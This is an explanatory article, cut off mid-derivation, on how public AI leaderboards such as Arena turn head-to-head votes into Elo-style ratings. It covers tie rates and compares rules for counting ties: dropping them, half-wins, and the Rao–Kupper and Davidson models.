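# Ranking frontier AI systems when head-to-head comparisons mostly end in ties

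## How do leaderboards rank AI systems from head-to-head votes?

An AI leaderboard is a public table that orders AI systems by some measure of quality. Many report the share of test questions that each system answers correctly. That works poorly for open-ended requests, such as a cover letter or a piece of advice, because it is very hard to write a program that grades the answers. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) gave this reason in *Chatbot Arena* for asking people instead. They showed visitors to their website two answers to the same request, asked which was better, and computed a ranking from the votes. The first table rated nine systems on about 4,700 votes. The site was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 systems and 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

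### One vote, from prompt to data

A user opens Arena's "battle mode" and types a prompt, which can be any request. Software then picks two systems and sends the prompt to both. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, each public system usually has the same chance of selection, with extra weight for new and leading ones. Some systems are unreleased and appear under codenames.

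The two answers appear side by side without names, and the user can vote for either one. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes two more buttons for users who are unsure, "tie" and "both are bad". A user who cannot decide may also keep chatting with both systems until one seems better, or leave without voting. Arena tells users that they are under no pressure to vote, so the recorded ties include only those that users chose to report.

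After the vote, the site reveals both names and samples a new pair for the next prompt. Only votes cast before the reveal count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Chiang and colleagues also used keyword filters to remove conversations that mentioned a system's name or maker, because a user who knows the name is no longer voting blind.

Each vote becomes one row of data that records system A, system B and the outcome. The published example in LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code behind the leaderboards, loads only those three columns. The basic calculation doesn't use the prompt or the answers.

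Analyses can score the same vote differently. A participant in ehalit's Hugging Face discussion *Human level representation?* quoted rating code that scores both "tie" and "both are bad" as 0.5, halfway between a win and a loss. The copy of Arena votes in Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* also scores a tie as 0.5, but it scores "both are bad" as 0, the same as a loss.

### The Bradley–Terry model and Elo points

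To get from rows to a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952, according to the survey by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Each system *i* has a single positive number, its strength γ, and the chance that *i* beats *j* is its share of the two strengths:

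$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\gamma_i}{\gamma_i + \gamma_j}$$

A system with strength 3 beats a system with strength 1 three times out of four. The ratio of their strengths is the win odds, meaning wins divided by losses, so doubling every strength leaves the odds unchanged.

Leaderboards seldom print strengths. They print ratings on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess players, which is the logarithm of the strength, stretched so that 400 points correspond to win odds of ten to one. The rating is R = 400 × log₁₀(γ) plus any constant. The Bradley–Terry formula then becomes the familiar chess one:

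$$E_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

E is A's expected score, the average result A should get against B when a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If A has 100 points more than B, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.562. A's expected score is then 1/(1 + 0.562), or about 64%.

| Gap in Elo points | Win odds | Expected score of the stronger system |
|---|---|---|
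| 7 | 1.04 | 51% |
| 34 | 1.22 | 55% |
| 100 | 1.78 | 64% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |

The top two rows of this table come from the November 2026 leaderboard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points, 7 more than Gemini 4 Argon in second place and 34 more than Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 in fifteenth. The leader should therefore collect about 55 points from 100 comparisons against Muse Spark 1.2. These predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so Arena could add a thousand points to every rating without changing them.

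Representing each system's strength with one number is a strong assumption. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A's expected score against C is 76% under the model, even if A and C have never been compared. This assumption makes it practical to rank 427 systems, because the model has only 426 free numbers to estimate, while the systems form 90,951 possible pairs. The drawback, as Fang and colleagues note, is that no set of strengths can reproduce a pattern in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A.

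### Why Arena refits every vote together

Arena did not start with the Bradley–Terry model. In 2023 it used the online Elo method from chess, which adjusts two ratings after each game and then forgets the game. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, write the update as

$$R_A^{\text{new}} = R_A + K\,(S_A - E_A)$$

where S is the actual result and K sets how far one result can move a rating. With K at 32, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 11.5 points for a win and loses about 20.5 for a defeat. A tie, scored as one half, costs it about 4.5 points, which go to the weaker system. Under this method a tie always pulls two unequal ratings together.

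The problem is that the ratings depend on the order of the votes. For example, two systems, A and B, both start at 1,000, again with K at 32, and each beats the other once. If A wins first, the ratings become 1,016 and 984. B then gains about 17.5 points for winning as the underdog, which leaves B at roughly 1,001.5 and A at 998.5. If B wins first, A finishes ahead by the same 3 points. The system that won last leads despite identical records, and 3 points are worth several places on the November leaderboard.

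Updating Elo ratings after each game suits chess. Players improve and decline, so recent games should count for more, and a federation can apply the update without a central archive. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), from the research group that then ran the site, argued that AI systems differ because the group had every vote on file and most systems do not change after release. The group had also seen a lot of instability in the online ratings, and had been dealing with it by computing Elo ratings for 1,000 random orderings of the votes.

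In December 2023 LMSYS switched to fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all votes at once. The fitting procedure, known as maximum likelihood, finds the ratings that make the complete table of results most probable. If every vote has equal weight, the total score these ratings predict for each system across all its comparisons equals the total it actually earned. The order of the votes has no effect on the ratings. LMSYS reported that the average ratings and the ranking barely moved. The switch improved the confidence intervals, the margins of error around each rating, which had been too wide.

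Companies can alter a hosted system without notice, which breaks the assumption that its strength is fixed. LMSYS therefore began to rate dated versions separately, and the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 rated 49 points higher than the June version. The group could not tell at the time whether users really preferred the older version or whether the mix of users and prompts had changed. Arena also shows some pairs far more often than others. Chiang and colleagues correct for this by weighting each vote by the inverse of its pair's chance of selection, so that heavily sampled pairs do not dominate the fit.

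A single vote now changes a system's rating very little. For a system with N votes against opponents of similar strength, one more win adds very roughly 350/N points, which is under a tenth of a point for a new system with 4,000 votes and less than a hundredth for a system with 80,000. The vote also shifts the ratings of systems that weren't in the comparison, though by even less, because all the ratings are linked through shared opponents. A new system needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

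### Two meanings of "tied"

In discussions of leaderboards, "tied" has two meanings. A single comparison is a tie when the judge names no winner, and the tie rate is the share of comparisons that end this way. Two systems are in a statistical tie when their ratings cannot be distinguished from the data. Arena calls two systems tied in this second sense if their margins of error allow overlapping ranges of rank.

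Either can happen without the other. Here are two invented match-ups, with a tie counted as half a win:

| | Wins | Ties | Losses | Score | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1,200 | 8,000 | 800 | 52% | 51.6% to 52.4% |
| C against D | 52 | 0 | 48 | 52% | 42% to 62% |

A and B tie in 80% of their comparisons, while C and D never tie. Both match-ups have the same score, which corresponds to a gap of about 14 Elo points. There is no reasonable doubt that A is ahead of B, but it is unclear whether C or D is better, mostly because A and B have more votes.

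A tie may be weak evidence of two systems' relative strength, although the online Elo update treats every tie as a sign that they are equally good. Tang and colleagues tested this assumption on 106,000 Arena comparisons. If ties reflected equal ability, they should be more common between systems with similar ratings. The tie rate was almost the same across rating gaps, falling only in the tenth of comparisons with the widest gaps, by 4 to 11%. The prompt mattered more. In a sample of 3,000 comparisons, ties were 37% more likely than average on the prompts that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, had graded as easiest. The 37% deserves some caution because the difficulty grades came from a single AI system. The rating-gap result does not depend on those grades and is the more direct evidence.

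### No place for a tie

The Bradley–Terry formula leaves no probability for a tie, because the chance that A beats B and the chance that B beats A add up to 1. Chiang and colleagues describe their method mainly for votes with a winner, and say that it extends to other kinds of feedback. But Arena voters can and do choose a tie, so whoever runs the leaderboard has to decide how those votes affect the ratings.

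One way to handle ties is the half-win rule, adopted by LMSYS in 2023, which counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. Another is to discard ties and fit the model only to comparisons with a winner. A third is to extend the formula to give ties their own probability, as the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models do.

How ties are counted can change a gap a great deal. A and B from the example are 14 points apart under the half-win rule. Without the ties, A has 1,200 wins in 2,000 comparisons, or 60%, and the gap is 70 points. Both figures are valid, but the first describes the average result of the next comparison, including a likely tie, and the second describes only comparisons with a winner. An Elo gap is hard to interpret without its tie rule, and more so as the tie rate rises.

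Arena publishes its text leaderboard both with and without ties. The top score is 1,526 points, from 4,273 votes, when Arena counts ties and 1,550 points, from 3,309 votes, when it drops them. Dropping ties also spreads out the scores, widening the gap between first and 300th place from 238 points to 337.

Stretching the scores would not by itself change the order. The order can change because systems tie at different rates and against different opponents, so the rule helps some more than others. A shift of a few points can reorder systems near the top, where neighbours are often a point apart, but it cannot lift a system past a rival 200 points ahead. With ties counted, systems from Google, Meta and Anthropic rank ninth, tenth and eleventh with 1,497, 1,497 and 1,496 points. Without ties, the Anthropic system moves up to ninth and the other two each drop a place.

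## How often do leading AI systems tie?

The tie rule matters more when more comparisons end in ties. Most comparisons on Arena, the largest public source of votes, do not. In 2023 and 2024, users pressed the "tie" button in roughly a fifth of comparisons. Including votes for "both are bad", a little over a third of comparisons had no winner. Ties are the majority in some narrower settings, such as tests that every leading system almost fully solves, or comparisons graded by a weak AI judge.

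### One log of votes, two tie rates

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 1,795,852 Arena votes on 129 systems, cast between May 2023 and August 2024. Users chose "tie" in 18.7% of the votes and "both are bad" in 17.0%, so 35.7% had no winner.

Other published tie rates for Arena run from about 20% to 40%, and most of the spread seems to come from how analysts handle "both are bad" votes. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Stoica, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports a 20.4% tie rate for 1,374,996 comparisons up to September 2024, but the team's conference slides give a rate of over a third. Figures from Chen and colleagues are consistent with both numbers. "Tie" votes make up 18.7% of all votes, or 22.5% when "both are bad" votes are excluded, and 20.4% lies between the two. Counting both types as ties gives 35.7%.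 The paper's rate therefore probably includes only "tie" votes and the slides' rate both types, though a different selection of votes may explain some of the gap.

Tang and colleagues report that ties make up roughly 30–40% of each of three Arena datasets. These figures are higher than the 20.4%, but they don't necessarily mean that ties have become much more common. The text votes appear to come from a release that *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) dates to June to August 2024, the last months of the log behind the 20.4% figure. Tang's group also uses only three outcomes (win, loss and draw), and a rate of 30–40% suggests that they counted "both are bad" votes as ties.

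| Arena votes | Period | Systems | Tie rate | What probably counts as a tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,795,852, text (Chen and colleagues) | May 2023 to Aug 2024 | 129 | 18.7% | "tie" only |
| The same votes | May 2023 to Aug 2024 | 129 | 35.7% | "tie" and "both are bad" |
| 1,374,996, text (Stoica and colleagues) | up to Sept 2024 | over 100 | 20.4% | "tie" only |
| 106,000, text (Tang and colleagues) | probably June to Aug 2024 | 55 | 30–40% | "tie" and "both are bad" |
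| 24,000, web search (Tang and colleagues) | released by 2025 | 13 | 30–40% | "tie" and "both are bad" |
| 30,000, images (Tang and colleagues) | released by 2025 | 17 | 30–40% | "tie" and "both are bad" |

Both buttons produce ties in the sense used here, because neither picks a winner, but they don't mean the same thing. In the model that Chen and colleagues use, a voter rejects both answers when neither is good enough to accept. One answer can still be clearly better than the other, but the vote doesn't record that. Other platforms give voters different buttons. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a leaderboard run by Scale AI, a data-labelling company, on which users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad". Users who find two answers equally mediocre have no button to say so, so a tie rate from that site would not be comparable with Arena's.

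### Ties among the top systems

The figures above average over every pairing, including mismatches between strong and weak systems. There is much less evidence on the leading systems alone. The slides by Stoica and colleagues chart the tie rate for each pairing among 25 top-ranked systems of 2024 on a colour scale that runs from 15% to 40%, which suggests that few of those pairings, if any, tied more than half the time.

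On Arena's November 2026 leaderboard, the top score is based on 4,273 votes, or 3,309 in the version without ties. If the same system is first in both versions, 964 of its comparisons, or 22.6%, were ties. That is close to the 2024 figures for the "tie" button. This estimate is rough because it covers one system against opponents of all strengths and may leave out "both are bad" votes.

Bakshi and colleagues sorted the pairs in the 2024 log by family and found that even near-copies tied less than half the time. Two versions of the same model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4 from March 2023 and from June 2023, tied in 44% of votes. Two sizes of the same generation, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion and with 70 billion parameters, tied in 43%, and unrelated systems tied in 35%. These rates must include "both are bad" votes, since the "tie" button alone accounts for under a fifth of votes. If rival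 companies' systems became as similar as two versions of one model, the 2024 voters would still have picked a winner in most comparisons.

Few published figures break tie rates down by type of task. The rough range is the same for text, search and images, but it is too wide to show whether one of them produces more ties than another. A tie rate for coding could be calculated from the data described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Each row records one of four outcomes and whether the conversation involved code, and coding made up about 26% of the new prompts. The article breaks down the prompts by category but not the outcomes, and no one seems to have published a tie rate for coding from the data since.

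### When a tie counts as a success

*GDPval*, by Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, compares AI systems with human professionals rather than with each other. Its 1,320 work tasks come from 44 occupations and include preparing a sales presentation or a care schedule. An expert in the occupation sees the request and two unlabelled pieces of work, one by the AI and one by a person, and ranks them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For a subset of 220 tasks, OpenAI collected three attempts per task from each system and had three experts grade each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per system. The best system in that first round, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

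"Won or tied" has since become a headline measure. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) announced that GPT‑5.2 Thinking had done at least as well as the human expert in 70.9% of comparisons. An appendix to the same announcement gives the share of clear wins, 49.8%. By subtraction, the system tied in 21.1% of comparisons and lost in 29.1%. The same arithmetic works for two other OpenAI systems, the older GPT‑5 and the more expensive GPT‑5.2 Pro:

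| System | Wins | Ties | Losses | Ties as successes | Ties as half | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑5 | 35.5% | 3.3% | 61.2% | 38.8% | 37.2% | 36.7% |
| GPT‑5.2 Thinking | 49.8% | 21.1% | 29.1% | 70.9% | 60.4% | 63.1% |
| GPT‑5.2 Pro | 60.0% | 14.1% | 25.9% | 74.1% | 67.1% | 69.8% |

The rule for counting ties hardly affects GPT‑5's score, because experts almost never called a tie, but it changes GPT‑5.2 Thinking's headline score by more than ten points. It also affects how large each improvement looks. From GPT‑5 to GPT‑5.2 Thinking, the wins-or-ties figure rises by 32 points and the share of clear wins by 14. From Thinking to Pro, wins-or-ties rises by only 3 points while clear wins rise by 10, so the headline figure makes Pro look barely better than Thinking.

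When ties count as successes, 50% no longer marks equality. If an AI system and a professional are equally good and experts call a tie 21.1% of the time, each wins about 39.5% of comparisons and "wins or ties" about 61%. Counting only clear wins has the opposite problem, because equal sides would both score below 50%. GPT‑5.2 Thinking won far more often than it lost, so its 49.8% share of clear wins doesn't mean that it trails the professionals. Counting each tie as half a win and dropping ties both put equality at 50%, and GPT‑5.2 Thinking is ahead under either rule.

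OpenAI also lists "no ties" results of 37.1%, 61.0% and 67.6% for the three systems. The appendix doesn't define "no ties", but the other two rows are labeled "ties allowed", so these results probably come from graders who had to pick a winner. If so, the experts split the close calls almost evenly, since all three results are within a point of the "ties as half" column.

Readers may see any of these versions, depending on the source. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes results from the public GDPval leaderboard, shows the win rate by default and offers wins plus ties as a menu option. In OpenAI's figures for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, the two measures differ by 21 points.

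### A narrower gap does not have to mean more ties

The gap between the top systems has shrunk. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the difference in Arena rating between first and tenth place fell from 11.9% to 5.4% in the year to early 2025, or from about 155 to 70 points for a leader rated around 1,300. On the November 2026 leaderboard, with ties counted, the gap is 29 points. The leader's expected score against the tenth system fell from about 71% to 60% and then to 54%. Some of this narrowing would have happened anyway, because Arena now ranks many more systems and a longer list tends to have a more crowded top.

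Other measures also put the leaders close together. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of the system of that name, lists six recent systems from three companies with scores between 58.7 and 65.7 on an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks.

Nobody seems to have published a series of tie rates among the top systems, so it is unclear whether ties have become more common as those systems' ratings have moved closer together. The limited evidence suggests little change. Tang and colleagues found that the tie rate barely depends on the rating gap, so a narrower gap between two systems should add few ties. The leader's tie rate of 22.6% in November 2026, if it counts only votes for the "tie" button, is also only slightly above the 18.7% for all systems two years earlier.

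The closest data to a time series comes from Chen and colleagues, who followed 2,231 pairs of systems that did not change between May 2023 and August 2024. Within the same pair, the share of "tie" votes stayed flat, with an estimated change of −0.09 percentage points a month (standard error 0.22), while the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 points a month. Fourteen of the pairs had plenty of votes both early and late in the period, and the "both are bad" share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% on average.

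Chen and colleagues attribute this rise to voters, who seem to have become harder to please as they got used to better AI. Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who first voted in 2024 were harsher from their first vote than people who had arrived in 2023. Harder prompts explain little of the rise, which remains after controlling for the prompt's language, content and difficulty. Across the whole site, better systems roughly made up for the higher standard, so the share of "both are bad" votes was 19.4% in the first month and 20.6% in the last.

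Counting both buttons as ties would have made two unchanged systems appear to be converging, because the combined rate would have risen by about 1.6 points a month.

Counting each tie as half a win can also shrink the rating gap between two systems, even when each is as likely as before to win a decisive comparison. A system that wins 60% of its decisive comparisons against a rival leads by 70 Elo points if there are no ties, 56 if a fifth of the comparisons are ties, and 42 if two fifths are. So a smaller gap on a leaderboard that counts ties is not independent evidence that the systems have become closer in quality, because part of the change could come from voters choosing a winner less often.

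In GDPval, ties rose from 3.3% for GPT‑5 to 21.1% for GPT‑5.2 Thinking, as one would expect if more AI work were about as good as a professional's. But GPT‑5.2 Pro did better still and tied less often, at 14.1%. Three systems are too few to separate a trend from differences in the systems' style or in how OpenAI gathered the grades.

### Where ties come from

A tie can arise in at least five ways, and only some of them depend much on how evenly matched the two systems are.

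- Both answers are right. This is the case in which leading systems really do tie most of the time. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the six systems listed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* score between 92.6% and 96.0%. Even the two lowest scorers miss only 7.4% and 6.8% of the questions, so they must both be right on at least 85.8%. Comparing any two of the six question by question would give ties almost everywhere.
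- Both answers are wrong, or too poor to accept. Arena's "both are bad" button collects these. They also turn up in automatic scoring. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine-learning research, compares agents task by task on two benchmarks. On one of them three agents scored zero on the same task, and those three tied pairs are most of the benchmark's four.
- The judge cannot tell the answers apart. *Webis-ArgQuality-20* is a collection of 13,952 comparisons between written arguments. Human judges called a tie in 14% to 18% of them, depending on whether they were judging logic, rhetoric or reasonableness in debate. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), AI judges worked on the same collection. Mistral-7B, a small open model, called a tie in as many as 92% of cases when its instructions were to reason step by step first. Larger models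 called far fewer. The arguments were the same, so the extra ties must have come from the judge.
- The scale is too coarse. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* rounds scores to three decimals, and only 4 of 168 pairs of agents on one benchmark and 6 of 189 on the other are tied. A finer scale cannot separate agents that have all reached the top of it, however. On one task that the study left out, five entries had a perfect 1.000, which would have added ten tied pairs at once. Judges who grade on a scale of one to ten run into this much sooner.
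- The verdict flips when the answers swap places. AI judges can favour an answer because it comes first or second, and the larger models in the argument study did pick the first argument more often than the second. Testers therefore often ask the judge twice, in both orders, and record a tie when the two verdicts disagree. Such a tie means that the order mattered more to the judge than the difference between the answers. The difference may be small, or the judge may just have a strong habit.

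## How do rating models count a tie?

An analyst has to decide how a tie affects the ratings, whatever caused it. Suppose system A wins 220 of 1,000 comparisons with system B, loses 180 and ties 600. A leads by 35 Elo points if the analyst drops the ties, 14 under the half-win rule, 22 under the Rao–Kupper model and 35 under the Davidson model. The figures differ because the four methods make different assumptions about what a tie is evidence of.

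### Dropping the ties

An analyst who drops ties keeps the 400 decisive comparisons and fits the ordinary Bradley–Terry model to them. With only two systems, the fitted ratio of strengths is simply the win odds:

$$\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_B} = \frac{220}{180} = 1.222, \qquad 400 \log_{10} 1.222 = 34.9$$

Leaving ties out assumes that they carry no information about which system is stronger. That is plausible for some ties, such as when a question is so easy that both systems get it right. But it also means, strangely, that A leads by 35 points whether there are no ties, 600, or 60,000. A wins 55% of the decisive comparisons, but its score over all 1,000 is 52% if a tie counts as half a win.

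### The half-win rule

The half-win rule keeps every comparison. A gets 220 + 300 = 520 points, B gets 180 + 300 = 480, and the Bradley–Terry formula does the rest:

$$R_A - R_B = 400 \log_{10} \frac{220 + 600/2}{180 + 600/2} = 400 \log_{10} 1.083 = 13.9$$

Both shortcuts are old. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a thesis at Virginia Polytechnic Institute, reports that analysts of the time either ignored ties or divided them between the two sides, equally or at random. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms on multiple data sets* (2022) calls dropping ties "forget" and the half-win rule "spread". It also lists "add", which credits both sides with a full win. In the example, "add" gives 820 wins against 780 and shrinks the gap to 9 points.

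The half-win rule contains no formula for how often two systems should tie. Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, call it a common heuristic and think it more natural to use a model in which ties have a probability of their own. But there is a tie formula that fits the rule exactly, and Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, worked out what it is. If E is A's expected score, then

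$$P(A \text{ wins}) = E^2, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = 2E(1-E), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = (1-E)^2$$

These are the chances for two tosses of a coin that lands on A's side with probability E. A wins if both tosses land on its side and ties if only one does. Edwards (2025) interprets the formula the same way in *Drawn Games and Tied Pools*, a study of how to estimate chess players' strengths. The formula therefore predicts that two equal systems will tie exactly half the time, regardless of the judges or the task. For the example, it predicts 270 wins, 499 ties and 230 losses, which is about 100 ties too few.

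The assumed tie rate between equals matters less for the ratings than for predicting ties. A half-win fit needs only the expected score to follow the Elo curve, so a 52% score counts the same however many ties it includes. When Szczecinski and Djebbi used the formula to predict ties in English Premier League football, where about a quarter of games end level, the predictions were particularly poor. They then kept the same ratings, lowered the assumed tie rate from a half to a third, and got results close to those of an algorithm they had built with an adjustable tie rate.

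### Rao–Kupper: differences too small to notice

In 1967 the statisticians Rao and Kupper based their account of ties on the judge. When the difference is small, some judges "may not be able to express any real preference", a phrase that *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) takes from them.

Their model works as follows. In each comparison, the judge perceives some difference in quality between the two sides. On average this difference equals the rating gap, but it varies from one comparison to the next along the same bell-like logistic curve that underlies the Bradley–Terry model. If the perceived difference favours A by more than a threshold, the judge picks A. If it favours B by more than the threshold, the judge picks B. Anything smaller is a tie. In terms of strengths:

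$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_A + \theta \gamma_B}, \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \frac{\gamma_B}{\gamma_B + \theta \gamma_A}$$

$$P(\text{tie}) = (\theta^2 - 1) \, P(A \text{ wins}) \, P(B \text{ wins})$$

The tie parameter θ is at least 1. The threshold is 400 × log₁₀(θ) Elo points, so when θ = 1 the threshold is zero and the model reduces to plain Bradley–Terry.

To fit the example, compare the chance of each side winning with the chance of it not winning. For A these odds are 220 to 780, or 0.2821, and in the model they equal γ_A/(θγ_B). For B they are 180 to 820, or 0.2195, and equal γ_B/(θγ_A). Dividing one by the other cancels θ, and multiplying them cancels the strengths:

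$$\left(\frac{\gamma_A}{\gamma_B}\right)^2 = \frac{0.2821}{0.2195} = 1.285, \qquad \theta^2 = \frac{1}{0.2821 \times 0.2195} = 16.15$$

The ratio of strengths is therefore 1.134, a gap of 21.8 points. θ is 4.02, which puts the threshold at 242 points, so a judge picks a winner only if one answer seems at least that much better than the other. For systems 22 points apart, nearly all of that difference has to come from chance variation in the prompt and answers.

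The threshold idea is a little older. The 1959 thesis used it with the normal curve instead of the logistic one, as did Glenn and David in 1960. When fitted to the example, the normal-curve version puts A ahead by 0.07 standard deviations of the perceived difference, with a threshold of 0.84. TrueSkill, Microsoft's rating system for online games, works the same way, and its threshold is called the draw margin.

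### Davidson: ties that leave the win odds alone

Davidson's 1970 model starts from a rule about choice, Luce's choice axiom. The axiom holds that the relative chances of picking two options do not depend on what else is on offer. If "tie" is one of the options, then adding it should leave the win odds between A and B where they were. In Davidson's model the chances of the three outcomes are proportional to

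$$A \text{ wins}: \gamma_A \qquad B \text{ wins}: \gamma_B \qquad \text{tie}: \nu\sqrt{\gamma_A \gamma_B}$$

and dividing each by their sum turns them into probabilities. The tie parameter ν can be any number from zero up, and at zero the Bradley–Terry model returns. The square root is the geometric mean of the two strengths. It is in the same units as the strengths themselves, so, as Firth, Kosmidis and Turner (2019), in *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties*, point out, ν has a direct meaning. Two equal systems tie with probability ν/(2 + ν).

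The fit is short. The win odds are γ_A/γ_B, so the ratio of strengths is 220/180 and the gap is 34.9 points, the same as when the analyst drops the ties. The tie parameter is the number of ties divided by the geometric mean of wins and losses:

$$\nu = \frac{600}{\sqrt{220 \times 180}} = \frac{600}{199.0} = 3.02$$

Equal systems would then tie 60% of the time. If the analyst had fixed ν at 2, equal systems would have tied 50% of the time, as under the half-win rule, and A would have led by 28 points. That is twice the half-win gap because the two scales differ by a factor of two when ν is 2.

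The model can also be seen as two stages, where the first decides whether there is a winner and the second, if there is one, picks it with Bradley–Terry probabilities. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, 2026) uses a two-stage model of this kind for AI judges that compare documents. For each feature, such as writing quality, that model estimates how likely the judge is to mention the feature and, when the judge does mention it, which document the judge favours on it.

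The Rao–Kupper model breaks Luce's axiom. In the example, it reproduces win odds of 1.22 with strengths in the ratio 1.13. The win odds are higher because the threshold counts close comparisons as ties, and the stronger system has more of an edge in the rest.

### The order agrees and the sizes do not

With two systems, all four treatments put A ahead whenever A has more wins than losses, but the size of the gap can differ greatly between treatments. The table below keeps the split of decisive comparisons at 55 to 45 and changes only the tie rate.

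| Tie rate | Ties dropped | Davidson | Rao–Kupper | Half-win rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 20% | 35 | 35 | 29 | 28 |
| 60% | 35 | 35 | 22 | 14 |
| 90% | 35 | 35 | 18 | 3 |

If each tie counts as half a win, the rating gap shrinks to zero as the share of ties approaches 100%. Under the Rao–Kupper model, the gap never falls below half of the 35 points, because the stronger system's ratio of wins to losses cannot exceed the square of the strength ratio, however large the tie threshold is.

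The Rao–Kupper and Davidson models both treat loss, tie and win as ordered outcomes, but they use different odds. Rao–Kupper compares all outcomes above a cut with all outcomes below it, so it compares A's 220 wins with the 780 comparisons that A did not win. Davidson compares adjacent outcomes, so it compares the same 220 wins with the 600 ties. Both are standard ways to model ordered outcomes. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) calls the first the cumulative link model and the second the adjacent categories model.

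A 22-point gap from one rating model therefore can't be compared directly with a 35-point gap from another, but expected scores can be compared. Fitted to the example, both Rao–Kupper and Davidson predict 22% wins, 60% ties and 18% losses, for a score of 52%, the same as under the half-win rule. Dropping the ties gives 55%, but of only the decisive comparisons. Since Rao–Kupper and Davidson both reproduce the results exactly, no amount of data on a single pair of systems could show which rating model is better. Testing them requires many systems with unequal gaps, which is how Stoica and colleagues compared them on Arena votes.

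The statistician H. A. David objected that when Davidson's model is fitted to a single pair, ties have no effect on the estimated gap, and Edwards agrees. Edwards compares two matches of 72 games. In one, a player wins 48 and loses 24. In the other, the player wins 32, loses 8 and draws 32, which is also 48 points to 24 if a draw counts as half a point. Davidson's model gives a strength ratio of 2 for the first match and 4 for the second, or gaps of 120 and 241 Elo points. Edwards prefers to count draws as half wins when estimating strengths, then fit the tie parameter with the strengths held fixed.

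Whether the objection is right depends, I think it is fair to say, on where the ties come from.

If A and B tie because they are about equally good, a long run of ties should shrink the estimated gap between them, and leaving the ties out of that estimate, as Davidson's model does, is a mistake. If they tie because many prompts are too easy to separate any two systems, the ties are weak evidence about the gap. Tang and colleagues found that the tie rate on Arena hardly depends on the rating gap, which favours the second explanation for chatbots.

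### Why Davidson's model ranks by points

In a balanced round robin, where every system meets every other equally often, Davidson's model ranks systems exactly by points, with two for a win and one for a tie. This follows from the square root in the model's tie formula.

The fit maximises the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of all the observed results. Take one comparison between systems *i* and *j*, and write D for the sum γ_i + γ_j + ν√(γ_iγ_j). Each possible result adds one of these terms:

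- a win for *i* adds ln γ_i − ln D
- a win for *j* adds ln γ_j − ln D
- a tie adds ½ ln γ_i + ½ ln γ_j + ln ν − ln D

The logarithm has turned the square root into a half, so a tie adds half of what a win would add for each side. Every comparison also subtracts the same ln D, whatever its result. Summing over all comparisons gives

$$\ln L = \sum_i s_i \ln \gamma_i + T \ln \nu - \sum_{i<j} n_{ij} \ln D_{ij}$$

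where s_i is system *i*'s wins plus half its ties, T is the total number of ties, and n_ij is the number of times that *i* and *j* met. Apart from the schedule, the results enter only through T and the totals s_i. Once the totals are known, it makes no difference which opponents a system beat and which it tied.

The ranking follows in one more step. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each strength is zero, which works out to

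$$s_i = \sum_j n_{ij} E_{ij}, \qquad E_{ij} = \frac{\gamma_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\nu\sqrt{\gamma_i\gamma_j}}{D_{ij}}$$

E_ij is *i*'s expected score against *j*, so the fitted strengths reproduce every system's actual total. Suppose all the n_ij are equal and *i* has a higher fitted strength than *k*. Then *i* has a higher expected score than *k* against every opponent they share, and more than one half against *k* itself, so its total must also be higher. Ranking by strength therefore gives the same order as ranking by points, and ν affects the sizes of the gaps but not the order.

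Arena's schedule is not balanced, so this guarantee does not hold there. A system that mostly meets strong rivals can rightly rank above one with a higher score.

### Why Rao–Kupper's model sometimes doesn't

The same exercise for Rao–Kupper gives a different result. Write p_ij for the chance that *i* beats *j*, and w_ij and t_ij for the numbers of wins and ties. The chance of a tie is (θ² − 1) times p_ij times p_ji, so a tie adds to the log-likelihood what a win for *i* and a win for *j* would add together, plus a constant:

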